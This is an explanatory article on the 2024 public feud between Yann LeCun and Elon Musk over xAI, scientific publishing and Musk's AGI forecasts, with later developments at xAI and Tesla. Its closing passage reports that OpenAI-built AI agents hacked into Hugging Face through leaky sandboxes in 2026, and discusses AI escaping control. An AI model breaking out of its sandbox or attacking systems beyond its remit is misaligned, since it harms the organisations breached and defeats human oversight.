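# Yann LeCun and Elon Musk's 2024 dispute on X over xAI, science and AGI forecasts

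## The two men and the xAI recruiting post of 27 May 2024

In the last week of May 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, began a public argument with Elon Musk on X, formerly Twitter, which Musk has owned since October 2022. Musk had advertised jobs at xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023, and LeCun posted a parody of the advertisement. Over the following week they argued about whether unpublished research is science, about Musk's politics, and about his forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

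LeCun, born near Paris in 1960, became known for convolutional neural networks, or ConvNets, which apply the same small filters across an image to find patterns. He developed them at Bell Labs in the late 1980s. His system for reading handwritten digits was used in bank machines that at one point processed 10% to 20% of all US cheques (Smith, *The rise of Yann LeCun*, 2025). He has taught at New York University since 2003, and in December 2013 he joined Facebook as founding director of its research lab, FAIR. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep neural networks.

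Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He also co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in late 2015, and left it after a disagreement with management. Leaving put him behind his competitors, which *Elon Musk is recruiting xAI staffers* (Hetzner, 2024) called a rare situation. He returned to AI with xAI. By May 2024 its only product was Grok, a chatbot built on a large language model (an AI system trained mainly to predict text).

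LeCun and Musk had quarrelled online since at least 2017, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk is being mocked by Meta's AI chief* (2024). In March 2024, LeCun had disputed Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year.

### The money and the pitch

On Sunday 26 May xAI, then ten months old, announced that it had raised $6 billion. The investors included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Fidelity and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal. The company planned to spend the money on its first products, computing infrastructure and research. Malay Mail (2024) reported that Musk valued xAI at $18 billion before the investment. The new money brought that to $24 billion, so the round's investors bought about a quarter of the company.

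Investors in xAI were paying largely for Musk's involvement. Hetzner pointed out that Grok did not yet rank with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and that Fidelity had written off almost three-quarters of its stake in Twitter. Fidelity still invested in xAI. According to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024), backers of Musk's other ventures got first refusal on the round. One participant said that investors who had raised questions about those ventures could not take part. In January, when the Financial Times first reported talks over a sum of this size, Musk had posted that xAI was not raising capital.

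xAI needed researchers as well as money. In a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by EMEA Tribune (2024), Tim Higgins cited estimates that perhaps a couple of hundred people were qualified to handle certain pressing problems in AI, and that the best candidates could easily get pay packages worth $1 million or more. Meta and Google had long drawn such people out of universities by letting them continue to publish their research. Musk instead offered speed, hard engineering problems, and the prospect of seeing one's ideas in use. Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, said when xAI launched that he had joined Musk to see whether the new technology could "make a dent in our understanding of the universe". One rival complained that it was hard to compete for candidates drawn to Musk. A manager at Musk's own Tesla had also left for xAI that spring.

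The offer also had a political side. Musk presented Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to chatbots he considered politically correct, and Higgins judged that this had attracted some like-minded engineers. Musk's recruiting post of Monday 27 May combined the two appeals. In it, he asked people to join if they believed in xAI's "mission of understanding the universe", which he said required "maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth, without regard to popularity or political correctness". Hetzner took this to mean that people who disliked Musk's politics need not apply.

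### The parody

LeCun replied in the same form. His post began "Join xAI if you can stand a boss who" and followed with three complaints (quoted in Gizmodo, 2024).

LeCun described Musk as a boss who claims that what you are working on "will be solved next ...". Musk had predicted in April that AGI would arrive by the following year, and had repeated the prediction the week before. LeCun wrote that the boss also claims the work "will kill everyone and must be stopped or paused (yay, vacation for 6 months!)". Musk put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 20%, and in 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. LeCun added that the boss claims to want a "maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth" but "spews crazy-ass ...", a jab at the unverified claims Musk passed on to his followers.

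The parody's complaints are not equally strong. A person can consistently believe that human-level AI is a year away and that it might be lethal, but it is harder to reconcile those beliefs with hiring people to build it. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta’s AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024) took the second complaint as a charge of hypocrisy on that ground. xAI gave an answer of a kind in its funding announcement, where it promised systems that would be "truthful, competent, and maximally beneficial for all of humanity". On that view, the danger is a reason to have a careful developer among those building the technology. The complaint about conspiracy theories is more direct, because LeCun holds Musk to the standard Musk had set for applicants a few hours earlier.

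LeCun also had a stake in xAI's hiring. He was chief scientist at Meta, which wanted to hire the same few hundred people, so his post telling them what Musk was like to work for was partly a recruiting effort.

In a follow-up, LeCun wrote that he liked Musk's cars, rockets, solar panels and satellite network, but very much disliked "his vengeful politics, his conspiracy theories, and his hype". He told another user that he was a scientist, not a business or product person. Musk then joined in, saying that LeCun was "just following orders".

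The phrase is the excuse people associate with the defendants at the Nuremberg trials. Musk's use of it implied that LeCun did what Meta told him and lacked a scientist's independence. "You don't seem to understand how research works," LeCun answered. Musk asked him what science he had done lately, and LeCun cited more than 80 technical papers, which started their argument about publishing. LeCun later described the day as "holiday fun", though Gizmodo thought it more hostile than either man acknowledged. Clem Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, said he would pick LeCun over Musk "every single day of the week".

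### Dates

VentureBeat has the feud igniting on Sunday 26 May. That is a day too early. The copy of LeCun's post embedded in Gizmodo carries the date 27 May, Business Insider and Higgins both place it on Monday, and Musk's recruiting post, which LeCun was parodying, also went up on Monday. VentureBeat may have taken the date from xAI's funding announcement, which did come out on the Sunday. The quarrel then ran as follows:

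- 27 May: Musk posts his invitation to join xAI, LeCun parodies it, and the two trade insults about LeCun's work.
- 28 May: LeCun writes that research which nobody publishes is not science.
- 2 June: LeCun publishes a long post setting out his objections to Musk under four subjects, namely secrecy, forecasts, politics and conspiracy theories.
- 3 June: The clash is still making news a week after it began, with a report by Shibu (2024), in *Meta’s AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash*, on the previous day's post.

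### What became of xAI

The 2024 recruiting drive raised the practical question of whether good researchers would join Musk and stay. By the spring of 2026, all of his xAI co-founders had left the company.

Musk merged xAI with X in March 2025. By February 2026 half of the founding team had left, and Fortune (2026) reported that the general counsel, the chief financial officer and the head of product engineering had also left in the past year. SpaceX bought xAI that month. On 12 March Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported the post alongside the exit of Guodong Zhang, the co-founder in charge of image generation. Four days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders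 remain* that two co-founders were left. They were Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, and Ross Nordeen, whom Business Insider described as Musk's "right-hand operator". Both had reportedly left by 28 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

SpaceX's purchase valued xAI at $250 billion, about ten times its valuation in May 2024. The comparison calls for some caution because xAI had absorbed X in the meantime, and no outsider set the price, since Musk also controlled SpaceX. Still, most investors in the May 2024 round probably did well on paper.

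### LeCun's own move, and his verdict

LeCun's position at Meta had also changed. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and put its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun now reported to Wang. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted large language models turned into products quickly, while LeCun had argued for years that such models would never reason and plan as people do. LeCun left late in 2025. He had been at the company for roughly 12 years, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Musk's gibe about orders looks weaker now, because LeCun quit when Meta's orders conflicted with his scientific views.

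LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), works on world models, which learn from video and spatial data as well as text how an environment changes and responds to actions. In March 2026, with about a dozen employees, it raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on*). Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm were among the backers. Alexandre LeBrun runs the company and LeCun is executive chair. LeCun called large language models a dead end at a conference in July (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

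In June 2026 LeCun, by then the founder of a rival firm, spoke about xAI again. He told CNBC that the company was "kind of a failure, frankly", because its founding team had gone. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was unsure whether they had left or Musk had fired them. Either way, he thought Musk had treated them so badly that he would now find it "very, very difficult" to hire top researchers. When CNBC asked if he believed xAI could compete at the frontier of AI, LeCun said "No, I don't", according to eWeek's *LeCun Calls Musk’s xAI a ‘Failure’, Warns of AI Bubble Burst* (2026). Musk had at some earlier point called LeCun "out of touch with AI for a long time".

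The departures are real, and Musk conceded part of the case when he said the company was not built right, but departures alone are a poor measure of failure. More than half of the researchers who wrote the paper introducing Llama, Meta's language model, left Meta within months of publishing it, while LeCun was chief AI scientist there. The departures also don't confirm the details of LeCun's 2024 parody. Musk blamed the way he had built the company, and LeCun blamed the way Musk had treated the team. Neither attributed the departures to the forecasts, talk of extinction or conspiracy theories that LeCun had warned applicants about.

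The prediction about the frontier soon met a harder test. In August 2026 Musk's AI unit, by then renamed SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6. It scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). That was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Fable 5. The previous model, Grok 4.5, stood at 56. Less than five months after the last co-founders left, then, the team that remained had caught up on this index with one of the two companies LeCun had said it could not compete with. (The unit's name has kept moving. In October Musk said that he would change it to SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence", as Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported.)

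xAI built two very large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and rents part of them out. LeCun told CNBC that this was the only way Musk could recoup the cost. The accounts give him some support. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI business made an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But the tenants include Google and Anthropic, and if xAI's strongest competitors are willing to pay for its capacity, that capacity is scarce, whatever xAI paid for it. LeCun's claim about hiring will take longer to test, because it concerns researchers who will decide over the next few years whether to work for Musk, and one good model in August is little evidence of what they will decide.

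## The argument over publishing and what counts as science

On 27 May Musk asked LeCun, "What 'science' have you done in the past 5 years?" According to Gizmodo, LeCun replied with a link to his page on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. He wrote that he had published over 80 technical papers since January 2022 and asked Musk, "What about you?" SiliconANGLE reported that Musk answered, "That's nothing, you're going soft. Try harder!"

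### What 80 papers show

LeCun's eighty papers between January 2022 and late May 2024 average one every eleven days. Nobody runs the experiments for that many papers and writes them up alone. A reader of Gary Marcus's newsletter joked that anyone who claims such a number has written no papers and runs a research lab. The head of a lab may become a co-author by suggesting the problem, debating the results or revising the text, while students and junior researchers write the code. How much the head contributes varies from paper to paper, but a count weights them all equally.

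In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview by the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun himself distinguishes directing a team's research from doing it. He says a doctoral adviser points a student towards an interesting area and waits for the student to come back with something. His stated approach to running FAIR was to hire the best people, point them in a good direction and get out of their way. If he followed it, he steered many of the 80 papers only lightly. Supervision is scientific work too, but Musk had asked what LeCun had done, and the number of papers is weak evidence of that.

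Publishing many papers is not evidence of their quality. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised LeCun for years, thought Musk had missed a chance to ask whether any of LeCun's papers mattered. Marcus could not think offhand of an important recent one that others had independently validated.

LeCun would have done better to name a paper, such as *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which was recent and which he wrote alone. He had posted it in June 2022, and it set out the plan for world models on which he later founded a company. The system he proposed would learn a simplified representation of the scene in a video and predict how that changes. It would not try to predict every pixel of the next frame, since most of that detail is unpredictable. The paper would not have satisfied Marcus, because it is a proposal and reports no experiments.

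### ConvNets in Tesla's cars

LeCun also defended papers by pointing to what people build from them. "Technological marvels don't just pop out of the vacuum," he wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat. He argued that they follow years or decades of research, which scientists share through papers. As an example, he said that every driver-assistance system in use relies on ConvNets, which he and his colleagues had introduced in a 1989 paper. Musk replied that Tesla did not use them much these days. LeCun said he was curious how Tesla could "possibly do real-time camera image understanding" without them in Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance and automated-driving software.

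ConvNets suit the job because they reuse their filters across the whole image, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. That matters in a car, where a modest computer has to keep up with several cameras at once.

The main alternative is the transformer, the design behind large language models. To use one on a picture, engineers cut the picture into small squares, turn each square into a list of numbers, and let the network compare every square with every other. A thousand squares need a million comparisons and two thousand need four million, so high-resolution pictures take a lot of computation. But it can be done, and researchers had published image transformers several years before the quarrel, which means LeCun's question had a possible answer.

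Tesla gave a detailed account of its software at its AI Day in August 2021, and the account supports LeCun as of that date. Andrej Karpathy, then the company's director of AI, explained that the images from each camera first passed through a RegNet, a type of ConvNet. A transformer then merged the results into one model of the car's surroundings. Researchers at LeCun's lab, FAIR, had published the RegNet design the year before. Tesla has since rebuilt FSD around a network that it trains to go from camera images to driving commands, and it has not described that network in the same detail. Musk may therefore have been right about "these days", but outsiders could not check, which was LeCun's complaint about secrecy.

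Even if Musk was right, his reply missed LeCun's point. Transformers also came from a published paper, Google's *Attention Is All You Need*, which LeCun said had been cited about 700 times before it was presented at a conference. A carmaker that replaces ConvNets with transformers is still using open research. LeCun overreached by saying "every single" system, since manufacturers don't publish their software and he could not have inspected it all, but his argument about where the technology came from doesn't depend on that claim.

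LeCun has since made the case with a different safety feature, automatic emergency braking. In the LeCun and Manyika interview, he recalls that ConvNets took over image recognition in 2013 and that within a few years cars had braking systems built on them. Europe made the systems mandatory, and he credits them with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions. Some of that credit belongs to the engineers who turned an image recognition method into a working braking system.

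Many onlookers wanted to argue about how to divide the credit between scientists and entrepreneurs. Albergotti (2024) described in Semafor's technology newsletter how Musk's fans dismissed LeCun as a man who just writes "papers", while LeCun's supporters played down entrepreneurs. Albergotti thought the comparison pointless because the American system needs both. He traced that system to Vannevar Bush, who ran US military research in the Second World War. Most of the technology was secret, and President Roosevelt asked Bush to open much of it up so that scientists and companies could develop it further. Mind Matters' *Musk and LeCun Have a Superficial Debate About Science* (2024) similarly argued that the two men were debating the wrong subject. ConvNets show why the credit is hard to divide. About 25 years passed between the 1989 paper and the braking systems, and few companies would wait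 that long for a return.

### Whether unpublished research is science

On 28 May LeCun made the stronger claim that unpublished research is "definitely not science". He argued that research has to be correct and reproducible to qualify as science, and that others can check this only if the researcher describes the work publicly in enough detail. He added that a person who turned unpublished research into a product might die rich but would be forgotten. Musk called this one of the dumbest things anyone had ever said.

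Marcus agreed with LeCun about Musk's politics and hype but disputed the remark about being forgotten. He said people will remember the electric cars, the reusable rockets and the Starlink satellites for a long time.

Part of the dispute arose because "publish" can mean either putting a paper in a scientific journal or making something public by any route. The physicist and science communicator Sabine Hossenfelder distinguished the two, according to 4gravitons' *Does Science Require Publication?* (2024), a blog post by another physicist. She thought scientists need journals in practice but not in principle, and that science requires making results public.

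LeCun meant "publish" in the broad sense and was not defending the gatekeeping of journals. He later clarified that research people do not publish "in some way" will probably have no impact. Researchers in his field routinely post their papers online months before reviewers approve them.

But the clarification also changed his claim from a definition, that unpublished research is not science, to a prediction, that unpublished research will probably have no impact. A single clear counterexample would refute the definition but not the prediction, which allows for exceptions as long as they are uncommon.

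Suppose a chemist at a battery company finds an additive that lets a cell survive 1,000 charges instead of 800. She tests it against untreated cells, and a colleague at another site repeats the test from her notes and gets the same result. The company uses the additive in its batteries but keeps the finding secret.

Suppose a chemist at a company gets a correct result and somebody reproduces it, but the company doesn't publish her notes. By LeCun's definition her work is not science, because no outsider can check it. If the company published the notes five years later, her work would become science under that definition, although the experiment had not changed.

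The prediction is more defensible, but only for one kind of impact. Millions of customers may get longer-lasting batteries, but other chemists learn nothing they can build on. A rival firm may spend three years finding the same additive, and an academic who could have explained why it works never hears of it. LeCun was probably right if he meant influence on later research, but the batteries are a counterexample if he meant influence of every kind.

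The example also shows a flaw in his argument for the definition. He moved from "others must be able to check" to "it must be public", but the chemist's colleague can check the work without it being public. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in secret, raises the same problem on a huge scale. The blog 4gravitons first accepts the unpopular conclusion that the project was not science. The Soviet Union had to start mostly from scratch, apart from some stolen secrets, and countries that want a bomb today still have to reinvent most of it. The blog then admits to contradicting itself, since the project's scientists wrote reports for one another, and suggests that people may be able to do science within a closed community, only more slowly.

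Under that post, a reader named Andrew Oh-Willeke raised what may be the best objection to LeCun's definition. He argued that scientists often hold results back, and that if a long delay does not stop research from being science, publication cannot be what makes it science. For example, physicists measuring the magnetism of the muon, a subatomic particle, kept their data encrypted until the last moment, and their work in the meantime is still regarded as science. The blogger replied that delays matter little unless they last lifetimes, and that the word "science" describes what a community does systematically, so a single act by one person cannot settle whether it applies. He added that a field where people must keep rediscovering the same thing has lost part of what makes science work. For that reason, he would not count military research and some corporate research as full-fledged science.

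His historical example is alchemy. Alchemists studied much of what chemists later studied and had some real insights, but they wrote almost entirely in code, so their discoveries did not accumulate. That changed only when natural philosophers started writing to one another as clearly as they could.

So publication matters a great deal to science as a collective enterprise, but much less to whether a single piece of work counts as science. This is easier to accept if the word "science" never had a sharp boundary. *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask*, a study of how scientists and the public think about science, notes that even "bird" resists strict definition. A penguin is a bird, but people find it a worse example than a robin. The chemist's secret additive may likewise be an untypical example of science, because it lacks the publication that the best examples share.

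Marcus reached a similar view and called LeCun's claim ridiculous. He accused LeCun of confusing publication, the common currency of science, with the discovery itself, and endorsed the biologist Colin Wright's point that companies do a lot of science internally. He also objected that plenty of published work is not very good science. That is true, but it doesn't refute LeCun, who had said publication was necessary for science, not that it was sufficient. Marcus did give LeCun credit for what he saw as a hint that AI had plenty of engineering and alchemy but too few basic principles.

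Clem Delangue of Hugging Face sided with LeCun, calling scientists who publish openly "the cornerstone of technological progress". Hugging Face makes money from a website where developers share AI models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in openness, though he could also claim to see its benefits daily.

LeCun has since made a better argument than his 2024 one. He told Manyika that an advance which nobody publishes is "not research, because you can fool yourself". In industrial labs he had watched ideas rise through the hierarchy and look amazing because no one challenged them. He said peer review is imperfect and can feel brutal, but it can prevent this. The battery company could fool itself in the same way. The chemist's colleague may have used the same faulty charger, and neither of them may want to disappoint a manager who has already announced the new battery. Outsiders would use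 different equipment and have no reason to go easy on the claim. This is a strong reason to trust secret results less, but it doesn't show that careful secret work isn't research.

### Secrecy at Musk's companies

In his long post of 2 June, LeCun turned the general argument into a complaint about Musk as an employer, saying that Musk kept his scientists' work secret. "Secrecy hampers progress and discourages talents from joining the effort," he wrote, according to Shibu. Musk did not reply directly that day but posted a meme parodying LeCun's posts. Its caption, preserved in a repost by Entireweb, called LeCun "Yan Lecan't".

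LeCun opened the same post with praise, including for Musk's stance on open source and patents. Both complicate the charge of secrecy. In March 2024 xAI had released the model behind Grok for anyone to download, and in 2014 Tesla had promised not to sue people who used its patents in good faith. But neither step fully substitutes for publishing a paper. Outsiders can run and test a released model without learning how the company trained it. Patents are already public, so Tesla's promise let other firms use its inventions but gave them little new information.

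Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, is a more awkward case for both men. In October 2019 a medical journal published Musk's *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (2019), a self-described white paper. It describes a device with up to 3,072 electrodes on 96 flexible threads, and a surgical robot that inserts six threads a minute, so a full set would take 16 minutes at that rate. The paper counts as publication by LeCun's own test, because it was specific enough for outside scientists to respond to, and some did so in the same journal on the same day, in Pisarchik, Maksimenko and Hramov's *From Novel Technology to Novel Applications* (2019).

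The paper listed its authors as Elon Musk and Neuralink. The author line names none of the scientists or engineers who built the threads, the chips or the robot. Outsiders could study the work, but the people who did it could not use the paper to show a future employer what they had done. LeCun told Manyika that a good idea may take twenty years to reach a product, if it ever does, so scientists "have to score something sooner", which they do with conference papers and citations. If he is right about what motivates researchers, leaving them off the author line takes that reward away, even when the company discloses the technology in full.

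LeCun's claim that secrecy puts off talented people is harder to support. He maintains that famously secretive companies struggle to build top AI research groups, and that a firm that forbids scientists to discuss their work will find it hard to hire good ones. But VentureBeat named OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of tight-lipped labs in 2024, when both were among the leaders of the field and had no obvious shortage of applicants. High pay, large computers and a chance to work on the best models evidently make up for much of the secrecy.

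LeCun also accepts more corporate secrecy than his posts suggested. In the LeCun and Manyika interview, he places work on a spectrum from basic research to engineering, with papers most useful at the basic end. Work close to a product depends on details of a company's own systems, and he accepts that a firm that wants to keep its competitive edge will stop publishing at some point. By that standard, much of Tesla's and SpaceX's work could stay private without his objecting.

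LeCun is least persuasive on hard problems. He told Manyika that if a group can solve a problem in secret, it "probably was not that difficult to begin with". But the atomic bomb was difficult, and the Manhattan Project built it in secret. The project had a large internal scientific community, which may be what a hard problem needs, and LeCun is more convincing when he mocks the idea of ten people building superhuman AI in isolation. However, a large company can also assemble such a community in secret.

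### Researchers and engineers

The argument resumed fourteen months later, again over a job advertisement. On 29 July 2025 Aditya Gupta, who worked at xAI, posted that the company was looking for "researchers and engineers" to expand its reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good outputs. According to NDTV, Musk replied that this "false nomenclature" was a thinly disguised way of describing "a two-tier engineering system" and that xAI was deleting it that day. "There are only engineers," he wrote. "Researcher is a relic term from academia." He claimed that SpaceX did more meaningful research on rockets and satellites than all the world's university labs combined, without using the "pretentious, low-accountability term". Gupta promptly corrected his advertisement to say he was "looking for solid engineers", according to The American Bazaar.

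LeCun replied in August that research and engineering are different jobs, and that a company that judges both by the same criteria risks killing breakthroughs. He argued that the great industrial laboratories had kept research separate from product engineering. He had seen this at Bell Labs and tried to reproduce it at FAIR. In his view, managers who steer scientists too closely get only the results they expected.

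Musk had a reasonable complaint about status. Labs can treat people who have ideas as superior to those who make them work, and in modern AI the same person often does both. A researcher testing a new training method must usually write fast, reliable code for thousands of processors, and an engineer who speeds up that code may make a new experiment possible. Abolishing a title could remove some snobbery. LeCun was an unlikely champion of pure science. In an earlier debate over whether deep learning had become a kind of alchemy, people had cast him as the engineer who cared about machines that work, in contrast to the psychologist Josh Tenenbaum, who wanted to understand how children learn. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* calls that contrast too simple, since LeCun sympathised with much of Tenenbaum's position.

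The practical disagreement is about "accountability". A manager can hold an engineer to account by checking whether the rocket flew or the model improved this quarter, but nobody can judge a twenty-year idea that way. LeCun would rely on the judgement of outsiders instead. If a lab's paper wins a prize at a major conference or collects two hundred citations in a few months, he thinks the lab's managers should pay attention, even if their product teams have ignored the paper. Only a company that publishes can use this check. A company that keeps its work secret and stops distinguishing researchers from engineers has to rely on its managers to recognise a good long-term idea, and at xAI the final judgement would be Musk's.

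## LeCun's attack on Musk's AI forecasts, and how they have fared

LeCun's parody mocked a boss who says your work "will be solved next year", and Musk had made promises of that kind for years. In 2019 he told investors on a call that Tesla would have one million self-driving taxis by 2020. He also said they would make Tesla a $500 billion company, according to Newsio's *Meta AI chief LeCun slams Elon Musk over ‘blatantly false’ predictions*. Tesla's market value passed $1 trillion in 2021 without them, and by June 2024 the company had not delivered one.

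His forecasts about AI in general were more recent. On 13 March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. On 8 April he spoke to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of Tesla's largest shareholders. KSL's *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human* quotes Musk as saying that if AGI means AI smarter than the smartest human, "it's probably next year, within two years".

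Musk's argument was mostly about hardware. In a passage reprinted by Marcus (2026) in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, he estimated that the computing hardware devoted to AI was growing tenfold at least every nine months, with software breakthroughs on top. Morris (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that Musk had until then expected full AGI only in 2029, and that he was trying to raise billions for xAI at the time.

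LeCun's reply to the March post began with "No." If Musk were right, he wrote, an AI system could learn to drive by itself in about 20 hours, the practice a 17-year-old needs. But there was still no "fully autonomous, reliable self-driving", he wrote, even though "we (you)" had millions of hours of human-labelled training data, with "(you)" referring to Tesla. VCPost's *Elon Musk Says AI Will 'Probably' be Smarter Than 'All Humans Combined'* also quotes him as saying that a cat reasons "much better than the biggest LLMs", or large language models.

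An obvious objection is that the teenager has already spent 17 years watching things move and guessing what other people are about to do, so the 20 hours only teach her to use the pedals and the steering wheel. LeCun would agree, since he thinks current AI lacks that background and hopes world models will supply it. He told TNW (2024) in April that machines would eventually overtake people, but that it would take a while and was "certainly not next year like our friend Elon has said".

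### "Blatantly false"

In his long post of 2 June, LeCun wrote that "expressing an ambitious vision for the future is great", but that telling the public "blatantly false predictions" was "very counterproductive (also illegal in some cases)". Shibu reports that LeCun gave three examples: "AGI next year", "1 million robotaxis by 2020" and "AGI will kill us all, lets pause".

Musk did not defend any of the forecasts. He posted the "Lecan't" meme that day, and on Monday 3 June he wrote that LeCun had been "out of touch with AI for a long time".

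Only the robotaxi promise was demonstrably false in June 2024. Its deadline had passed more than three years earlier, and Tesla had no robotaxis. LeCun had a good argument that the AGI forecast was unlikely to come true, but he could not yet know that it was false because its deadline was still at least 18 months away.

Musk had not predicted that "AGI will kill us all". At an AI safety summit in November 2023, he said there was "some chance, above zero", that it would happen. Because he gave only a chance, human survival so far does not refute his warning. "Lets pause" is a proposal, so people can think it foolish, but it cannot be false.

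The best defence of LeCun's list is that Musk's record on robotaxis was a reason to discount what he said about AGI. Marcus makes this case at length. He complains that reporters repeat each new forecast without checking how the previous ones turned out, and says that Musk's errors always favour his share price. Such a pattern is a reason to give the forecasts little weight, but it doesn't show that any particular one is false.

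### Whether any of it was illegal

LeCun did not say which forecasts he thought were illegal. Tesla's self-driving claims are the most likely candidate, because they had drawn legal scrutiny. Insurance Journal (2024) reported in October that the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating them, and that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had brought a case.

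California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled on 16 December 2025 that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly in its marketing, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The administrative judge who heard the case said the name Autopilot followed a "long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity, Electrek (2026) reported. She wanted to suspend Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to correct its marketing first. Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and had already changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that Tesla would keep its licences.

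That ruling is about what Tesla called its products. Investors challenged Musk's claims more directly, suing over statements that he and Tesla made about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in September 2024. She held that most of the statements were too general to sue over, were not false when made, or fell under a legal protection for statements about the future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2025 (Perera, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*, 2025). It refused to reconsider in January 2026 because the investors had not adequately alleged either falsity or "scienter", the legal term for a culpable state of mind, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving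 Technology* (2026).

LeCun was right about Tesla's marketing in California 18 months before the ruling, but the investors' case does not support what he said about Musk's forecasts. It also does not clear Musk of dishonesty, because the judges ruled on the investors' written complaint and no jury heard evidence about what Musk believed. Tesla owners are pursuing similar claims in separate lawsuits, according to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*.

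LeCun later went further than calling Musk's forecasts "false". In a post quoted in Futurism's *I don't hate Elon. I hate his lies*, he imagined Musk admitting he had lied "again and again" about Full Self-Driving for eight years. Musk lied only if he did not believe his own dates, and someone who was always too optimistic would have missed the same deadlines.

### The warning of catastrophe

In March 2023, Musk signed a letter calling for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He founded xAI the same year, despite putting the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

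Musk never expected the pause to happen. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he signed because he wanted his view on the record. He thought the most likely outcome of AI was good and wanted strong regulation to reduce the chance of a bad one.

Musk explained why he builds the technology anyway in a podcast with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on 20 October 2026. According to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that the threat to human survival remained but that no individual could stop a worldwide race. He could watch or take part, and taking part might give him some influence over its direction. He plans to build curious, truth-seeking AI because he believes a curious machine would find a thriving humanity more interesting than an empty universe. He also proposed that each leading lab let its main competitors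 test a new model for a week before release.

Someone can consistently fear a race and still join it if they cannot stop it and can improve how it ends. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that joining helps. In the same interview, Musk said that he had founded OpenAI as an open, safety-minded counterweight to the technology giants, and that it ended up setting off the fiercest race in the industry. The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which put safety first, intensified that race. On Musk's own account, then, two companies founded to make AI safer had already sped up the race. He needs a reason to think that xAI is different, and curiosity is a weak one, since nobody knows how to guarantee that a machine's curiosity would make it protect people.

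LeCun had dismissed the danger because he expected people to be careful. At a Meta event in June 2023, he called the idea that humanity might accidentally create a superintelligence that escapes its control "just preposterous". He said people were "not stupid enough" to give great power to systems that nobody had thoroughly tested in sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers try out software (Fortune, 2023). In a post that Joerg Weiss quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, LeCun called making superhuman AI safe "eminently doable". He thought the risk left by doing it imperfectly would be worth taking, as with driving or flying.

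In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, the company whose chief executive had sided with LeCun in 2024. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents did not worry him. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and accused Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives of frightening the public.

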